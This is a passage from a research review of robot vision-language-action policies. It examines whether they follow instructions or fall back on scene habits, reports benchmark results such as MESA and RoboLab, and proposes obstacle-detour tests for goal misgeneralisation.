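Most of the evidence so far comes from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, with a few dozen demonstrations of each task in nearly the same scene. It's unclear how much of their behaviour is typical of robot policies in general and how much results from this kind of training.

Yang and colleagues tested five policies fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations, in 120 new simulated tasks. None of the training demonstrations came from these scenes, so no scene had a usual task. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, π0-FAST in 15.5%, and the other three in 7.2% or less. Using unfamiliar scenes removes scene habits but evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy follows instructions, though the low success rates could have many causes.

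The choice of object seems to be one of them. The benchmark records each time a robot grasps a wrong object, even if it later completes the task. One robot, for example, completed its task but also put an orange in the bin without being asked. π0.5's success fell to 15.3% when the instructions were vaguer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model not understanding the goal. But a vaguer instruction also gives less information about the goal, so the drop may partly reflect a harder task.

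The broader policy does look clearly better at handling moved objects. In two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of rollouts with the objects at random positions within 20 cm of their normal place. The LIBERO version managed about 60% when Singh and Kanjilal moved its target 14 cm. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and many of the random positions were closer than 20 cm, but it suggests that narrow fine-tuning causes much of the dependence on an object's position.

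Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, tested a middle case. They fine-tuned policies on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, but every demonstration had its own layout and its own set of distractors, so the scene didn't reveal the task. At test time, the simulator checked the instructed task and the other tasks that the distractors made possible. If $S$ is the rate of completing the instructed task and $D$ the rate of completing one of the others, the *language following rate* is

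$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}.$$

This formula leaves out the rollouts that complete neither, as the ratio of shape to texture did in the image experiments. The success rates are also available, though, so $D$ can be calculated. The last two columns below are approximate because they assume that each rate was computed from its suite's totals.

| π0.5 on MESA | Completed instructed task | Language following rate | Completed another task | Completed neither |
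|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks, new distractors | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| Targets in the untrained half of the table | 68.6% | 84.5% | 13% | 19% |
| New combinations of practised steps | 46.7% | 81.5% | 11% | 43% |
| New categories of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |

On practised tasks, π0.5 was about three times as likely to complete nothing as to complete a wrong task. The second row partly tests whether the robot goes to the usual place out of habit. In training, the target objects in these tasks were always on one side of the table, and in the test they were on the other. A robot drawn to the practised side would often have taken a distractor there. π0.5 mostly did not, whereas SmolVLA failed completely with its held-out pairings. MESA's more varied training may explain the difference, but π0.5 is also a larger model with more pretraining.

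With new categories of object, π0.5 completed more wrong tasks than right ones. No scene had a usual task, so this can't be a scene habit. It shows that a robot can competently handle the wrong object simply because it can't connect the requested name with anything in view. A general language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, points the same way. It controlled the arms by calling functions and had no training on the tasks. In the two-armed version of the benchmark, it completed 52.4% of tasks with new categories, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, although it did worse than π0.5 on practised tasks. (It had only ten rollouts per task, and the mix of tasks differed between suites.)

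Training on a wider variety of tasks didn't consistently improve π0 or π0.5 when Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations of each of 736 more tasks without training for longer. Policies trained only on DROID performed too poorly in MESA's scenes for the benchmark to rank them.

RoboLab and MESA use scenes in which the robot has no strong habit, so neither sets an instruction against one. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this with its broadly trained model π0.7. According to OpenMOSS's summary of *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the company asked the robot to clear a table by putting dishes where rubbish had gone in training and rubbish where dishes had gone, and to move food from the microwave to the fridge instead of the other way round. π0.7 overcame the habit clearly more often than earlier models.

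These reversals are good counterfactual goals because they use familiar objects, words and places. But a plate is harder to drop into a bin than a napkin is, so the robot could still fail because the movement is difficult. Counting how often each item ended up in its usual place, the requested place or neither would show how many of the remaining failures come from habit.

### Whether policies ignore language

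Researchers disagree about how to describe these failures. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus concluded that policies largely ignore the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) attributes the failures to training data in which the scene determines the task. Its remedy is to train the policy so that actions carry more information about the instruction.

LangForce cites higher success on four simulated tasks as confirmation that its policy uses the instruction more. The policy averaged 66.5% success, with gains of 13.6 points for putting a carrot on a plate and 15.0 for putting an eggplant in a basket. But the four tasks use different objects, so a policy could identify each task from the picture and improve without using the instruction more. A more direct test would keep one task's scene and give the policy a different instruction that is feasible there.

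Chen, Hou and colleagues think that policies use the instruction, but to select a familiar behaviour that may be wrong for the scene. Their strongest evidence comes from the Goal suite, where 44 of the 99 rollouts with familiar behaviour followed another trained task or a mixture instead of the original task. On Long and Spatial, where they also changed the instruction, 14 of 125 did. A policy that ignored language would stay with the original task, so the evidence for their view is much weaker on those two suites.

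*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* takes a third position, that the answer depends on whether a policy needs language to succeed. Rewording the instruction hurt performance only on suites where the policy needed language. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports something similar for a policy that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Corrupting this reasoning lowered performance by only 4.7 points on Long, where the scene usually determines the task.

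Policies do respond to language in some cases. Jang and colleagues saw GR00T switch between practised tasks on request. They also compared the robot's first movement with and without an instruction. For five of six checkpoints, a real instruction nearly always changed the movement more than random noise did. For π0.5, the change was no larger than noise in 22% of rollouts, mostly on three tasks. One of these was π0.5's default task, where the instruction matched what the robot would have done anyway.

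Still, "ignores language" is a fair description of some policies on some suites. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, did almost as well on Object when the instruction named another object. The third position explains this best because it predicts when the instruction will matter. It doesn't predict what a policy will do with a new instruction once language matters, and the account of familiar behaviours is more useful there. On Goal, for example, π0.5 needs the instruction but succeeds on only about a fifth of LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks.

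The three positions therefore conflict less than their wording suggests. They differ most on cases like π0.5 on Object, where a wrong instruction cuts the policy's success rate by about two thirds, but the policy often still reaches for the old target when given a new instruction in a familiar scene. The crossed test with the mug and the tin would help here, because a policy would act differently depending on whether it ignores the instruction, uses it to select an old movement, or follows it.

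### When a target deserves to be called a goal

A robot that took the right object in every row of the table would be choosing by name, but it could still be following a fairly simple rule, such as "move towards the thing that matches the noun and close the gripper". Whether that counts as having a goal is partly a matter of definition. Under a practical standard proposed by Koch and colleagues, describing an agent as pursuing something should help predict what it does. For a robot arm, the description should help predict more than the usual reaching movement.

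One test places a box between the gripper and the mug, leaving a way around the side. If the robot is pursuing the mug, it should go around the box, and if one way is closed, it should try the other. If it has only learned a reach that ends at the mug, it should push into the box or stop. The detour should also depend on the instruction, so when the robot is told to lift the bowl, a box that blocks only the mug should make no difference.

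Rerouting alone isn't conclusive, because the policy may have practised avoiding boxes, or the obstacle may push the robot's arm onto another familiar path. The experimenter would need obstacles that weren't in training, and a check that the robot can follow the detour when the instruction describes it step by step. A failed detour is even harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the robot lacks the skill.

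Other tests use the same idea. If someone moves the mug while the arm is on its way, a robot pursuing it should change direction, and if the mug slips out of the gripper, the robot should try again. A purely reactive policy might do this too, because an ungrasped mug on a table looks like the start of a demonstration. Stopping is perhaps more revealing, because a robot pursuing the instructed outcome should stop once it is reached, even halfway through a practised sequence. When Fang and colleagues told a robot to put only the apple on the tray, it usually failed this test by adding the banana.

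There is little evidence on detours. Glossop and colleagues' mobile robot often failed to return to its task after avoiding a person, but gaps in its training images may explain that. *RoboARC* (2026) comes closer to a test with physical obstacles. It tests π0.5 and three other DROID-trained policies on 18 puzzles with spatial constraints, such as a hedgehog in a cage, with three runs per policy on each puzzle. But the puzzles test whether a policy can solve a difficult physical problem, so a failure would be weak evidence that the policy was pursuing the wrong object.

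Blocking the robot's path would also help to show what kind of habit it has. Suppose the robot is told to lift the mug but heads for the bowl on the left, and a box stands in its way. If it goes round the box and takes the bowl, it is pursuing the bowl or the place with some flexibility, like Koch and colleagues' maze agents, which found their way to the corner where the cheese used to be. If it pushes into the box, it has a habitual movement but probably not a rival goal. In an ordinary test, without the box, both robots would be recorded as taking the wrong object, but only the first fits the description of goal misgeneralisation well.
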